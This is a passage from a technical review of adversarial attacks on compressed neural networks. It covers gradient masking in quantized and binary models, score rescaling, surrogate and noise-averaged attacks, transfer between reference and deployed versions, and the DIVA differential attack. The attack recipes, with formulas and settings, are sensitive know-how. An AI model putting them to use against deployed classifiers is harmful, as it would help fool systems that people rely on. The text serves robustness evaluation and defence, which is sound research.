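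Wang and colleagues didn't test the additive formula itself. Adding $\tau\,\text{sign}(w)$ changes the relative sizes of the weights, so it can alter some labels and perhaps some real robustness. Masking is therefore an inference for gradient inhibition in general, though the grey-image argument makes it very hard to avoid for the MNIST result. The inference is weaker for hash compression, because the reductions there were much smaller (at most 30%). Pruning itself may have helped a little. On CIFAR-10 it cut C&W's success from 99.5% to 85.0% and lengthened the perturbations from 2.06 to 3.55, but the attack ran for only 100 iterations, and a longer run might have removed the difference.

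Liu and Wen (2023), two members of the original team, later extended the defence in *Model Compression Hardens Deep Neural Networks*. They combine a hashed classifier with new forms of gradient inhibition that suppress and randomize the gradient. They report large falls in attack success, including under "strong adaptive white-box" attacks. These results would be evidence of robustness only if the attacks rescaled the scores to undo the suppression and averaged over the randomness.

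### Binary networks and rescaled scores

Defences often succeed because of bad gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on bad gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes gradients that are missing or incorrect because an operation isn't differentiable, gradients that vary at random, and gradients that vanish or explode. Compressed models and imperfect hardware can produce all of these. Rounded activations have no useful derivative, noisy circuits give a different gradient on each run, and saturated scores make gradients vanish.

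Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, looked for the cause in binary networks, an extreme form of quantization in which each weight is +1 or −1. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 steps of PGD at an $\epsilon$ of 8/255. By this measure the binary networks looked remarkably robust, as the accuracies under attack show:

| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | PGD, rescaled scores |
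|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

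The last column shows the results of a small repair, in which the attacker multiplies all the scores by a positive constant $\beta$ before the softmax. This reverses the multiplication of Wang and colleagues, and it too leaves every label unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 20 becomes a margin of 2, the correct class's probability drops to 0.88, and its error term goes from nearly zero to −0.12. Gupta and Ajanthan note that rescaling helps sign-based attacks by making some zero gradients non-zero. One such constant reduced the binary VGG-16's accuracy under attack from 78.01% to 0.01%.

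The constant needs some care. By the chain rule, the rescaled gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L(\beta)}{\partial x} = \big(p(\beta) - y\big)^{\!\top} \beta J$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every score with respect to every input value. A large $\beta$ saturates the error term, and a $\beta$ of zero wipes out the product. One of their methods sets $\beta$ so that the singular values of $\beta J$, which describe how strongly it stretches signals in different directions, average 1. It then lowers $\beta$ if necessary to keep the correct class's probability at least 0.01 below certainty. Their other method tries a range of values for each image and picks the one at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the input.

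A fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 weakened the attack on adversarially trained networks. The full-precision network kept 61.27% accuracy under PGD with this $\beta$, compared with 48.73% under the unmodified attack. A likely reason is that these networks already have small margins. Shrinking the margins further makes all the wrong classes look about equally likely, so the attack pushes towards all of them instead of the nearest one.

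These adversarially trained networks are also an example of real robustness. The better-chosen rescaling lowered accuracy under attack only from 48.73% to 47.17% for the full-precision network, and from 41.34% to 40.67% for one with binary weights. It helped the attacker so little because the gradients were already informative. The binary versions were less robust than the full-precision one under every variant of PGD that Gupta and Ajanthan tried.

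Full-precision models can also mask their gradients. FGSM left a full-precision ResNet-50 with 21.64% accuracy, and rescaling lowered that to 5.70%. A comparison between a reference model and its compressed version can therefore overestimate the robustness of either one, so each needs an attack tuned to it. Not all binary networks mask their gradients. Those designed for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers in floating point and add scaling factors between layers, and Gupta and Ajanthan found that plain FGSM and PGD fooled these networks completely.

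### Staircases in quantized networks

If the owner rounds only the weights, the output is still a continuous function of the input, because the rounding happens once, before any image arrives. The attacker can differentiate it as usual, and the gradient masking in networks with binary weights alone came from saturation. If the network also rounds its activations, the output changes in steps, and the derivative is zero across each step and undefined at its edges. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along each path through the network, so a single zero blocks that path.

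An attacker who has the weights can use the straight-through estimator from quantization-aware training, which gives an approximate but nonzero gradient while the loss at each step is still the real one. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on edge devices, describes the apparent resistance of heavily quantized models as a false sense of security. It lists other workarounds: averaging gradients over random variations, searching without gradients, and computing the perturbation on a smooth full-precision surrogate.

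Rounding can also hide the gradient from an attacker who estimates it from outputs alone, by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how the scores change. If the device stores pixels in 8 bits, with levels about 0.004 apart, a change of 0.0001 will usually be rounded away, making the gradient appear to be zero. A change large enough to cross levels gives a rough estimate of the slope.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) reviews an earlier experiment whose results are consistent with this. Rounding the activations hampered FGSM, its iterative version and one attack that estimates gradients, but not C&W or a gradient-estimating attack designed for noisy functions. Rounding only the weights made no difference. This seems to conflict with Gupta and Ajanthan's result for binary networks, but they quantized every layer, including the last, and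 without scaling factors a last layer of +1s and −1s can produce very large scores.

The 2024 paper itself draws a conclusion more favourable to quantization. It tested direct attacks on networks with 1 to 16 bits and found that even successful attacks needed larger perturbations. This held both for attacks that use gradients and for those that don't, so masked gradients can't be the whole explanation, and some of the resistance may be real. But a gradient-free attack can also struggle when a network's outputs change in steps, because it searches by comparing outputs, and these often stay the same. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, Gupta and Ajanthan found that Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, left 21.45% accuracy. Ordinary PGD left 8.57%, and PGD with rescaled scores left 0.03%. A check that relied on Square Attack would have overestimated the network's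 robustness by more than 21 points.

Sometimes the software can't run the attacks an evaluation needs. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) compared pruning, 8-bit quantization and distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, and concluded that quantization preserved robustness best. The pruned and distilled networks were tested against seven attacks, but the quantized ones against only three, because the quantization framework couldn't run a backward pass. FGSM and PGD were among the four left out. Two of the remaining three, C&W and a variant of it, also normally need gradients, so it matters how the attack software obtained them. The comparison doesn't establish that the quantized networks would hold up under all seven attacks.

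### A surrogate attack on microcontrollers

*Breaking TinyML*, by Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, avoids the staircase that quantization creates by never differentiating the quantized model. The attacker sees only a small device's output labels, trains an unquantized surrogate on 50,000 of them, and runs PGD or FGSM on the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates agreed with the 8-bit model on about 83% of images, which was enough for the attacks to transfer. At an $\epsilon$ of 8/255, PGD cut the 8-bit model's accuracy by 47.30 points, from 85.30% to 38.00%. The best attack that uses the model's confidence scores had cut it by 19.70 points.

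That second figure comes from an earlier study by Costa and Pinto, which started from a slightly higher accuracy (87.50%) and used different perturbation sizes. The full set of results, given here as percentage points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, is more informative than the headline comparison:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | 8-bit model | Full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on a surrogate | labels | 47.3 | 44.6 |
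| FGSM on a surrogate | labels | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| ZOO (gradient estimation) | scores | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Square Attack, limit on each pixel | scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Square Attack, limit on total length | scores | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| GeoDA (boundary estimation) | labels | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Huckelberry and colleagues' surrogate attack did about equal damage to the quantized and unquantized models, which suggests that it exploits weaknesses the two share. They conclude instead that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. Quantization did change the performance of the attacks that rely on scores. ZOO, which estimates the gradient by nudging pixels, had no effect on the 8-bit model. Its recorded perturbation size was 0.00, so it seems not to have moved away from the original image.

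The Boundary Attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, keeping the label wrong throughout. It was almost equally destructive on both models, which shows that the 8-bit model has plenty of adversarial inputs. However, they were further from the original images, with a recorded perturbation of 0.08 on the 8-bit model and 0.01 on the full-precision one. Either the 8-bit model was somewhat more robust to small perturbations, or the staircase stopped the search from getting closer to the original. The surrogate attack supports the second explanation, since it did slightly more damage to the 8-bit model with perturbations of only 0.03.

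A surrogate does not always produce a strong attack. When the task was only to detect whether a person was in the picture, the attack lowered accuracy by at most 12.7 points. One version of Square Attack lowered it by 26.4 points, although with far larger changes to individual pixels.

### Noise in the hardware

Analog chips compute with physical quantities such as currents, so the same image can produce slightly different results between runs. An attacker who takes one gradient from such a chip, or from a simulation of it, gets a noisy estimate. If a component of the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single measurement has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 measurements raises this to 84%, because averaging 25 independent errors divides their standard deviation by five.

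The standard name for this repair is expectation over transformation:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x L(\theta_t, x, y)$$

Each $\theta_t$ is the model with a fresh sample of noise. The attacker doesn't know which noisy version is running, so they try to maximize the average loss over all the versions that might be.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, measured how much this can matter for parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at an $\epsilon$ of 4/255. Without noise, it kept 50.94% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Noise in the weights seemed to raise this to 60.60%, but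 when the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy was only 44.50%, more than six points below the network without noise. All the noisy networks they tested, including versions of a vision transformer, did better than the baseline under ordinary PGD and worse under the averaged attack.

The experiments used simulated Gaussian noise whose strength was learned in training. A chip's noise may have a different distribution and could provide real robustness gains, but demonstrating them requires averaging over the noise in the same way. Some hardware errors stay constant once the chip leaves the factory. Averaging over repeated runs on one chip doesn't remove them, and it doesn't need to, because an attacker with access to that chip faces a single, slightly altered model.

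### Signs that separate masking from robustness

Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of gradient masking, and each has a simple rationale.

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so it should do at least as well.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. Someone who knows the weights can do everything that an outsider can.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class.
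4. Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks found none.
5. A larger $\epsilon$ doesn't raise the success rate.

Wang and colleagues' multiplied MNIST network clearly shows the last symptom, since untargeted FGSM succeeded on 1.1% of images at $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25. Gradient inhibition, tested at an $\epsilon$ large enough to erase the digit, comes close to showing the third.

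*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats the second symptom as a strong indication of masking and adds that masking and real robustness can occur together. A model that resists white-box attacks well and black-box attacks moderately probably has some of each. Attackers can conveniently run a black-box test on a compressed model by computing perturbations on the full-precision original. In Gupta and Ajanthan's experiments, this attack beat PGD run on the binary networks themselves. Extra iterations didn't help PGD, which also pointed to masking. A larger $\epsilon$ did help, so the networks would have passed a check for the fifth symptom alone. They attribute this to PGD's random starting point, which can land on adversarial inputs more easily when $\epsilon$ is larger.

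A network can pass all five tests and still be masking its gradients. Parametric noise injection showed no sign of masking when its developers ran all five, but Popovic and colleagues then broke the defense by averaging gradients. They recommend adding attacks that average gradients to the tests, and warn that even this may not catch every case.

Rescaling the scores by a positive constant tests more directly for one cause. It can't change any predicted label, so if it changes the measured robustness, the earlier measurement was wrong. An unchanged result doesn't show that the measurement was right, because, as Gupta and Ajanthan note, a single constant can't restore the gradient in directions where the Jacobian is zero, which can happen behind a layer of rounded activations.

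## Whether attacks transfer between the reference and deployed models

Developers usually test robustness on the reference model, but attackers may send their images to the deployed one. The results are weak evidence about the deployed model's robustness unless adversarial inputs for one version also work on the other. Transfer between versions was nearly complete in some experiments, but in others the attacks lost about half their effect. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things.

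### Direct vulnerability, transfer and gradient alignment

A model's direct vulnerability is how badly it performs when the attacker computes the perturbation on that model. The reference and deployed versions each have their own direct vulnerability.

Transfer is the extent to which perturbations computed on one version of a model cause errors in the other. An attacker who downloads a public model to attack products built from it needs perturbations to transfer from the reference model to the deployed one. An attacker who extracts a model from a phone to attack the original in the cloud needs them to transfer from the deployed model to the reference model.

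Gradient alignment compares the two versions' input gradients, $g_R$ and $g_D$, on the same input. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_R \cdot g_D}{\|g_R\|\,\|g_D\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, compare transfer with direct vulnerability through a ratio they call transfer efficiency:

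$$\frac{c - t}{c - d}$$

Here $c$ is the target model's clean accuracy, $t$ its accuracy on images made on the other version, and $d$ its accuracy on images made on the target itself. If a model scores 60% on clean inputs, 20% under direct attack and 30% under transfer, the efficiency is 30/40, or 0.75. A value above 1 means images made on the other version lowered accuracy more than images made on the target itself, which is a symptom of gradient masking.

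Two versions of a model can be equally vulnerable to direct attacks and still resist each other's adversarial images. In that case, low transfer protects only against attackers who can't access the deployed model. High transfer is more informative because any transferred image that stays within $\epsilon$ and fools the deployed model is an adversarial example for it. The model's worst-case accuracy therefore can't be higher than its accuracy under the transfer attack.

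### How compression moves the decision boundary

Let $m_R(x)$ be the margin by which the reference model's score for the correct class exceeds its best score for a wrong one. The decision boundary is where this margin is zero. Compression adds an error $e(x)$:

$$m_D(x) = m_R(x) + e(x)$$

Suppose PGD moves an image's margin from 5 to −8. If compression shifts the perturbed image's margin by at most 0.5, the deployed model misclassifies it too. Now suppose another attack stops as soon as the label changes, at a margin of −0.01. Any shift $e$ above 0.01 restores the correct label, so the image has a roughly even chance of transferring.

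The same formula predicts that clean images will change label mainly when they lie near the boundary. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested this by converting five public models with four standard toolkits. Three 8-bit conversions of ResNet-50 kept its accuracy but changed 2.4% to 4.1% of its decisions, mostly on images where the original model's top two probabilities were close. In one 8-bit conversion of a small vision transformer, 84% of the changed decisions were on the tenth of images with the smallest margins. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a much lower rate for a network trained with quantization in mind. Of its 964,920 predictions, 240 changed label, all near a boundary. Both studies used only clean inputs.

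Compression can also tilt the boundary. Close to an image the boundary is roughly flat, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If $g_D$ is the deployed model's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the reference model's gradient, a step of length $r$ along the reference model's gradient raises the deployed model's loss by about $r\,\|g_D\|\cos\theta$. The same step along $g_D$ raises it by about $r\,\|g_D\|$. At least for small steps, $\cos\theta$ is therefore the share of the effect that transfers, so the attack loses 8% of its effect at a cosine of 0.92 and all of it at a cosine of zero.

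Rounding every weight slightly adds many small errors that partly cancel, so it should change the gradient's direction only a little. Deleting half the weights and retraining the rest changes the model more. Pruning can also weaken transfer because, according to *RaPA* (2025), adversarial perturbations tend to rely heavily on a small subset of the source model's parameters. If pruning deletes those parameters, the perturbation may stop working.

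Gradient alignment alone doesn't determine whether an attack transfers. The two models can have different margins, so attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other, even though the cosine between the models' gradients is the same both ways. In *TREND* (2020), adversarial images made on networks that round their inputs to 2 bits fooled other networks far more easily than images made on those other networks fooled the 2-bit ones.

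### Early experiments on pruning and quantization

In *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2020, first posted in 2018), Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked each compressed model directly. They also tested whether attacks made on the original model worked on the compressed one, and vice versa. They used two small networks, LeNet5 on MNIST (99.36% clean accuracy) and CifarNet on CIFAR-10 (85.93%). They compressed these by pruning individual weights or quantizing both weights and activations, then retrained them for 300 to 350 epochs. The attacks were two iterative gradient methods and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary.

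Adversarial images transferred in both directions between the original and moderately pruned networks. At the density where pruning had just begun to reduce accuracy, images made on the original worked slightly less well on the pruned network. Images made on extremely sparse networks failed on the original, but those networks had also lost much of their clean accuracy. These results don't fit the paper's conclusion that attacks from heavily pruned models are effective against the original.

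Quantization had almost no effect on transfer above 8 bits. At 4 bits, transfer weakened somewhat, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to clipping. Their 4-bit format has one integer bit and three fractional bits, so large weights are all clipped to the same maximum. An attack on the original model exploits its largest weights, which clipping makes equal to other large weights.

Zhao and colleagues also trained pairs of uncompressed networks from different random starting points. Only 7% of the adversarial images made with DeepFool transferred between the two LeNet5 networks, and 60% between the two CifarNets. Retraining from scratch can therefore greatly reduce transfer, even without compression.

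In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020), Matachana, Co and colleagues studied universal perturbations, each of which has to work on many images, so an attacker can compute one in advance and apply it to whatever a device's camera sees. They attacked versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, at an $\epsilon$ of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

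Perturbations made on a network that was pruned after training and then fine-tuned did as much damage to the original network as perturbations made on the original itself. Perturbations from a network pruned during training did only about half as much damage, even though that method pruned more lightly, removing 10% of the filters in each layer, while the other removed 30% of the units in one block. This suggests that training history mattered more than the number of parts removed. The comparison on CIFAR-10 is confounded because pruning during training lowered clean accuracy from 94.0% to 79.5%. On SVHN, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and the network pruned during training still resisted perturbations from the other models better.

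The networks quantized to 2 to 4 bits seemed more robust on CIFAR-10, where perturbations computed on them caused errors on 54% to 63% of images. Perturbations computed on the full-precision or post-pruned networks caused the quantized networks to make errors on at least 67%, so some of the apparent robustness came from masked gradients. Quantization made little difference on SVHN.

Pruning does not appear to defend networks against direct attacks. In *BreakingBED*, Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) pruned CIFAR-10 networks by half in several ways and attacked each one with PGD. Every kind of pruning made the networks somewhat less robust. All versions of ResNet-20, pruned and unpruned, fell below 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, within five steps.

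### Pruned and 8-bit decoders of brain signals

Rehman and Shafique's AERIAL study, published in September 2026, separates the three measurements most clearly. Its models identify which of four movements a person is imagining from electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical signals from the scalp. The data come from nine people. Rehman and Shafique trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, from three random seeds each. They compared the full-precision models with versions that had 30%, 50% or 70% of their weights removed and with simulated 8-bit versions, some quantized after training and some fine-tuned with quantization. They attacked the models using PGD with 20 steps and five restarts.

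The table shows results at an $\epsilon$ of 0.005, measured on standardized signals. It lists transfer efficiency from the full-precision model to the compressed one first, then the reverse.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under direct PGD | Transfer efficiency | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% | | |
| EEGNet, 8-bit after training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 0.994 / 0.997 | 0.998 |
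| EEGNet, 8-bit fine-tuned | 57.45% | 22.52% | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EEGNet, 50% pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% | 0.963 / 0.928 | 0.921 |
| EEGNet, 70% pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% | | |
| ShallowConvNet, full precision | 57.73% | 42.39% | | |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit after training | 57.60% | 42.08% | 0.979 / 0.996 | 0.996 |
| ShallowConvNet, 50% pruned | 57.47% | 42.12% | 0.897 / 0.904 | 0.901 |

Pruning half the weights had little effect on clean accuracy or direct vulnerability, but it slightly weakened transfer in both directions for all nine people. An attacker who used the wrong version would do roughly 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points less damage. The 8-bit models stayed close to the full-precision models on every measure.

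The 70% pruned EEGNet has the highest accuracy under attack of all the EEGNet versions, but its 24.01% is slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing with four classes. The model therefore had almost no accuracy to lose, and Rehman and Shafique treat it as over-compressed rather than robust.

Gradient alignment and transfer both fell as compression increased. Within a single condition, however, the correlation between them across people was not consistently significant, and Rehman and Shafique don't claim that misalignment causes the loss of transfer.

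They also ran the 8-bit models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded AI, using Nvidia's TensorRT software. For EEGNet, the simulation and the device gave the same prediction on 97.4% of clean inputs and 97.8% of adversarial ones. For ShallowConvNet, agreement was about 95% on both. Accuracy under attack differed by at most 0.54 points. Part of EEGNet still ran in 32-bit arithmetic on the device, which may help explain its closer agreement. The check used one seed and perturbations computed in advance, so it doesn't rule out an attack tuned to the device.

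### Desktop and mobile runtimes

Moving a model to another device without quantizing it changes attack success very little. In *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, Eslami Abyane and Hemmati compared TensorFlow and PyTorch on a desktop with their mobile versions on an Android phone. They used three ImageNet classifiers and 3,000 images that the desktop models all classified correctly. Attack success was nearly the same on both platforms. The one clear exception was the Boundary Attack, whose success on one PyTorch model fell by 12.5% on the phone.

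Quantizing the phone models to 8 bits lowered the success of every attack, by a median of 3.6% for FGSM, 2.4% for its iterative version and 23.8% for the Boundary Attack. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati therefore recommend quantization as a low-overhead defence. But they computed every adversarial image on the desktop model, because the mobile software provided no gradients, so their experiment measures transfer and can't show whether the quantized models would resist attacks computed on them.

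The large fall for the Boundary Attack fits the margin formula, because this attack ends just past the original model's decision boundary. Saving the images with 8-bit pixels pushed some of them back across it even before the model was quantized. FGSM and its iterative version use the full $\epsilon$ and usually end farther past the boundary.

Newer conversion tools reproduce full-precision models even more closely. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions that Rane tested made the same decision as the original model on every input. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one model on seven classes of hardware and found identical 32-bit predictions on all 1,000 inputs. Two devices gave identical 8-bit predictions only when they used the same routine for integer arithmetic. Otherwise, the devices agreed on 958 to 965 inputs, although accuracy was preserved.

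A model can therefore have more than one 8-bit version. Quantization tools set the step sizes from a sample of data, and Rane found that two ResNet-50 builds made with different samples disagreed on 3.4% of images. Some standard 8-bit conversions failed, with EfficientNet losing between 9 and 84 points of accuracy depending on the toolkit.

### Why the results conflict

Transfer was poorest in Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre's *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019). They trained networks with 1 to 4 bits and attacked them with iterative FGSM at an $\epsilon$ of 0.03. The transfer efficiencies below are calculated from the networks' accuracies.

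| Network (weights and activations) | Clean | Direct attack | Transfer from full precision | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 88% | 6% | 26% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 2-bit | 87% | 6% | 32% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 1-bit | 79% | 66% | 64% | 1.15 |
| SVHN, 4-bit | 95% | 10% | 53% | 0.49 |
| SVHN, 2-bit | 95% | 11% | 54% | 0.49 |

Bernhard and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the versions' gradients was close to zero. They also suggest that rounding sometimes cancels a perturbation. Both are plausible explanations for the reduced transfer at such low precision. But they trained a separate network for each bit width instead of rounding a finished one, and Zhao and colleagues' uncompressed pairs show that separate training can reduce transfer by itself. Testing transfer to a second full-precision network, trained from a new random start, would have shown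 how much of the reduction was due to quantization.

The 1-bit network's efficiency of 1.15 overstates transfer because masking made the direct attack fail. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from outputs and copes well with noisy functions, cut the network's accuracy to 16% directly and to 64% by transfer, an efficiency of 0.24. Masking also makes attacks built on such a network transfer poorly. Iterative FGSM images made on the 1-bit network left the full-precision network at 88% accuracy, one point below its clean score. Masking doesn't explain the other rows, where direct attacks worked well.

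Transfer also depends on the attack. C&W has a setting that makes it continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen amount. With this setting tuned for transfer, C&W cut the 4-bit SVHN network's accuracy to 23%, compared with 53% under iterative FGSM. Its perturbations were smaller overall but changed some pixels much more. *David and Goliath* (2024) likewise found that transfer from 32-bit to 16-bit and 8-bit models depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. Under PGD, the 8-bit model's accuracy fell only after the distortion passed a threshold, and then in steps.

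Adversarial patches, which strongly change a small area of the image, remain more effective at low precision than one might expect from these results. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) made patches on a full-precision ResNet-34. Patches covering 8% of the image succeeded 98% of the time on that model, 65% on a 5-bit version and 52% on a 2-bit version. Guesmi and colleagues emphasize how well patches transfer, though the success rate fell by almost half at 2 bits.

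Low precision doesn't always reduce transfer. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) found that when the source and target have different architectures, images made on a substitute model with very few bits can transfer much better. The surrogate attack in *Breaking TinyML* worked about equally well on 8-bit and full-precision models.

### When the reference model is a fair proxy

A strict 32-bit conversion reproduces the reference model's decisions almost exactly, so robustness results should carry over unless an attacker searches for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary.

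The reference model is a reasonable proxy for an 8-bit model if the developer rounded an already trained network, rounding preserved clean accuracy, and the attack uses its full $\epsilon$. AERIAL supports this for average accuracy under attack, but only on two small EEG networks. Image classifiers need a separate check. Rane suggests comparing the two models' decisions on the 200 inputs with the smallest margins in the reference model. This check caught all 40 image-model builds that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. It tests whether conversion altered the model but does not measure robustness.

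The reference model is a poor proxy for deployed models that were trained at very low precision, pruned during training, or made less accurate by conversion. For a network pruned after training, the reference model can accurately predict vulnerability to attacks built directly on that network, yet still overestimate how well attacks transfer. Attacks that stop at the decision boundary are unsuitable for comparing the two models at any precision, because tiny differences between the models undo them.

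Even a good proxy is reliable only on average. Two versions of a model can have the same accuracy under attack but disagree on several percent of inputs, and an attacker can search for inputs on which they disagree, as the differential attack DIVA does.

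## Attacks on the difference between two versions of a model

In a differential attack, the attacker looks for an input that the deployed model gets wrong and the reference model gets right. Some ordinary images already have this property, because two versions with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on many inputs.

### How similar accuracy hides disagreement

Hao and colleagues, who designed the differential attack DIVA, measured this disagreement on 30,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared three full-precision classifiers with 8-bit versions they had fine-tuned for two epochs with quantization-aware training.

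| Network | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 8-bit | Only full precision correct | Only 8-bit correct | Exactly one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

The gap in accuracy depends on the difference between the two counts, and the disagreement depends on their sum. For ResNet50, the difference is 585 images (2%) and the sum is 2,435 images (8.1%).

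Hao and colleagues took this measure, called instability, from *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020), which found that 14% to 17% of images received different classifications on different phones. Part of that variation came from the phones' image processing and file compression. As Hao and colleagues use it, the measure leaves out images to which the two versions assign different wrong labels. Rane's results suggest that such images can be common. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50 changed accuracy by only 0.15 points but altered about 320 of 7,854 decisions. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so the remaining changes, roughly 100, replaced one wrong label with another.

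When compressed language models answer multiple-choice questions, roughly as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, even though most answers are right before compression. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that correct answers usually have larger margins, so a smaller share of them change. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and compression changes 5% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. Then 35 right answers become wrong, and 75 wrong answers change. If 30 of those 75 become right, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, although 110 answers have changed.

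*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantization as random noise added to the margin $m$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that a decision changes is

$$P(\text{change} \mid m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for a decision exactly on the boundary, 16% at a margin of $\sigma$ and 2% at $2\sigma$. The paper tested the formula on reward models, which score the answers of language models, and between 88.9% and 100% of the changed decisions had margins below $2\sigma$. Few ordinary inputs lie that close to a boundary, but an attacker can move an input there.

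### How DIVA works

DIVA changes only the input. (By contrast, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained a model's weights so that quantization itself would cause errors.) Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DIVA}}(x, y) = p_R(y \mid x) - c \, p_D(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_R$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities that the reference and deployed models assign to the true label $y$, and $c$ is a constant that the attacker chooses. The loss is high when the reference model is confident of the true label and the deployed model is not. The attacker maximizes it with PGD, using a gradient from each model at every step:

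$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla p_R(y \mid x^t) - c \, \nabla p_D(y \mid x^t)\big)\Big)$$

Hao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/255 and took up to 20 steps of 1/255, starting from the original image.

Even when the two versions' margins have nearly parallel gradients, the two terms usually don't cancel, because the probabilities change at different rates. With only two classes, the gradient of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the margin. Suppose the reference model gives the true label a probability of 0.99 and the deployed model gives it 0.90. The factors are 0.0099 and 0.09, so with $c = 1$ the deployed model's term dominates and the step lowers both probabilities. If they later reach 0.6 and 0.1, the factors are 0.24 and 0.09. The reference model's term now dominates, so the next step moves back towards the true label, which tends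 to keep the search where the two models disagree.

A larger $c$ makes DIVA more like an ordinary attack on the deployed model and puts less weight on keeping the reference model correct. Raising $c$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of images that fooled the deployed model from 95.1–97.0% to 97.6–98.0%, but on average more of those images also fooled the reference model. The best value was 10 for one network, 1 for another and 0.1 for the third. Even 0.001 worked fairly well, probably because the reference model's gradient is almost zero when it assigns the label a probability near 1, so the deployed model's term can still determine the sign of the step.

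### Results on ImageNet

Hao and colleagues attacked 3,000 images that all the relevant models classified correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the deployed model misclassified the altered image while the reference model still classified it correctly.

| Attack | Weights the attacker has | Success on 8-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| DIVA | both models | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA | deployed model only | 71.1–96.2% |
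| DIVA | neither | 30.3–77.2% |
| Ordinary PGD | deployed model only | 30.2–50.9% |

Hao and colleagues replaced missing weights by training imitation models on the deployed model's outputs for 12,811 images that had not been used to fine-tune the original models. An attack without the weights of either version relies on two imitations, and their errors add up.

Ordinary PGD scored lower because its images often fooled both models. On ResNet50, it fooled the 8-bit model on 98.7% of images but fooled that model alone on only 40.8%. DIVA avoided this problem with little loss in attack success, fooling the 8-bit ResNet50 on 97.0% of images.

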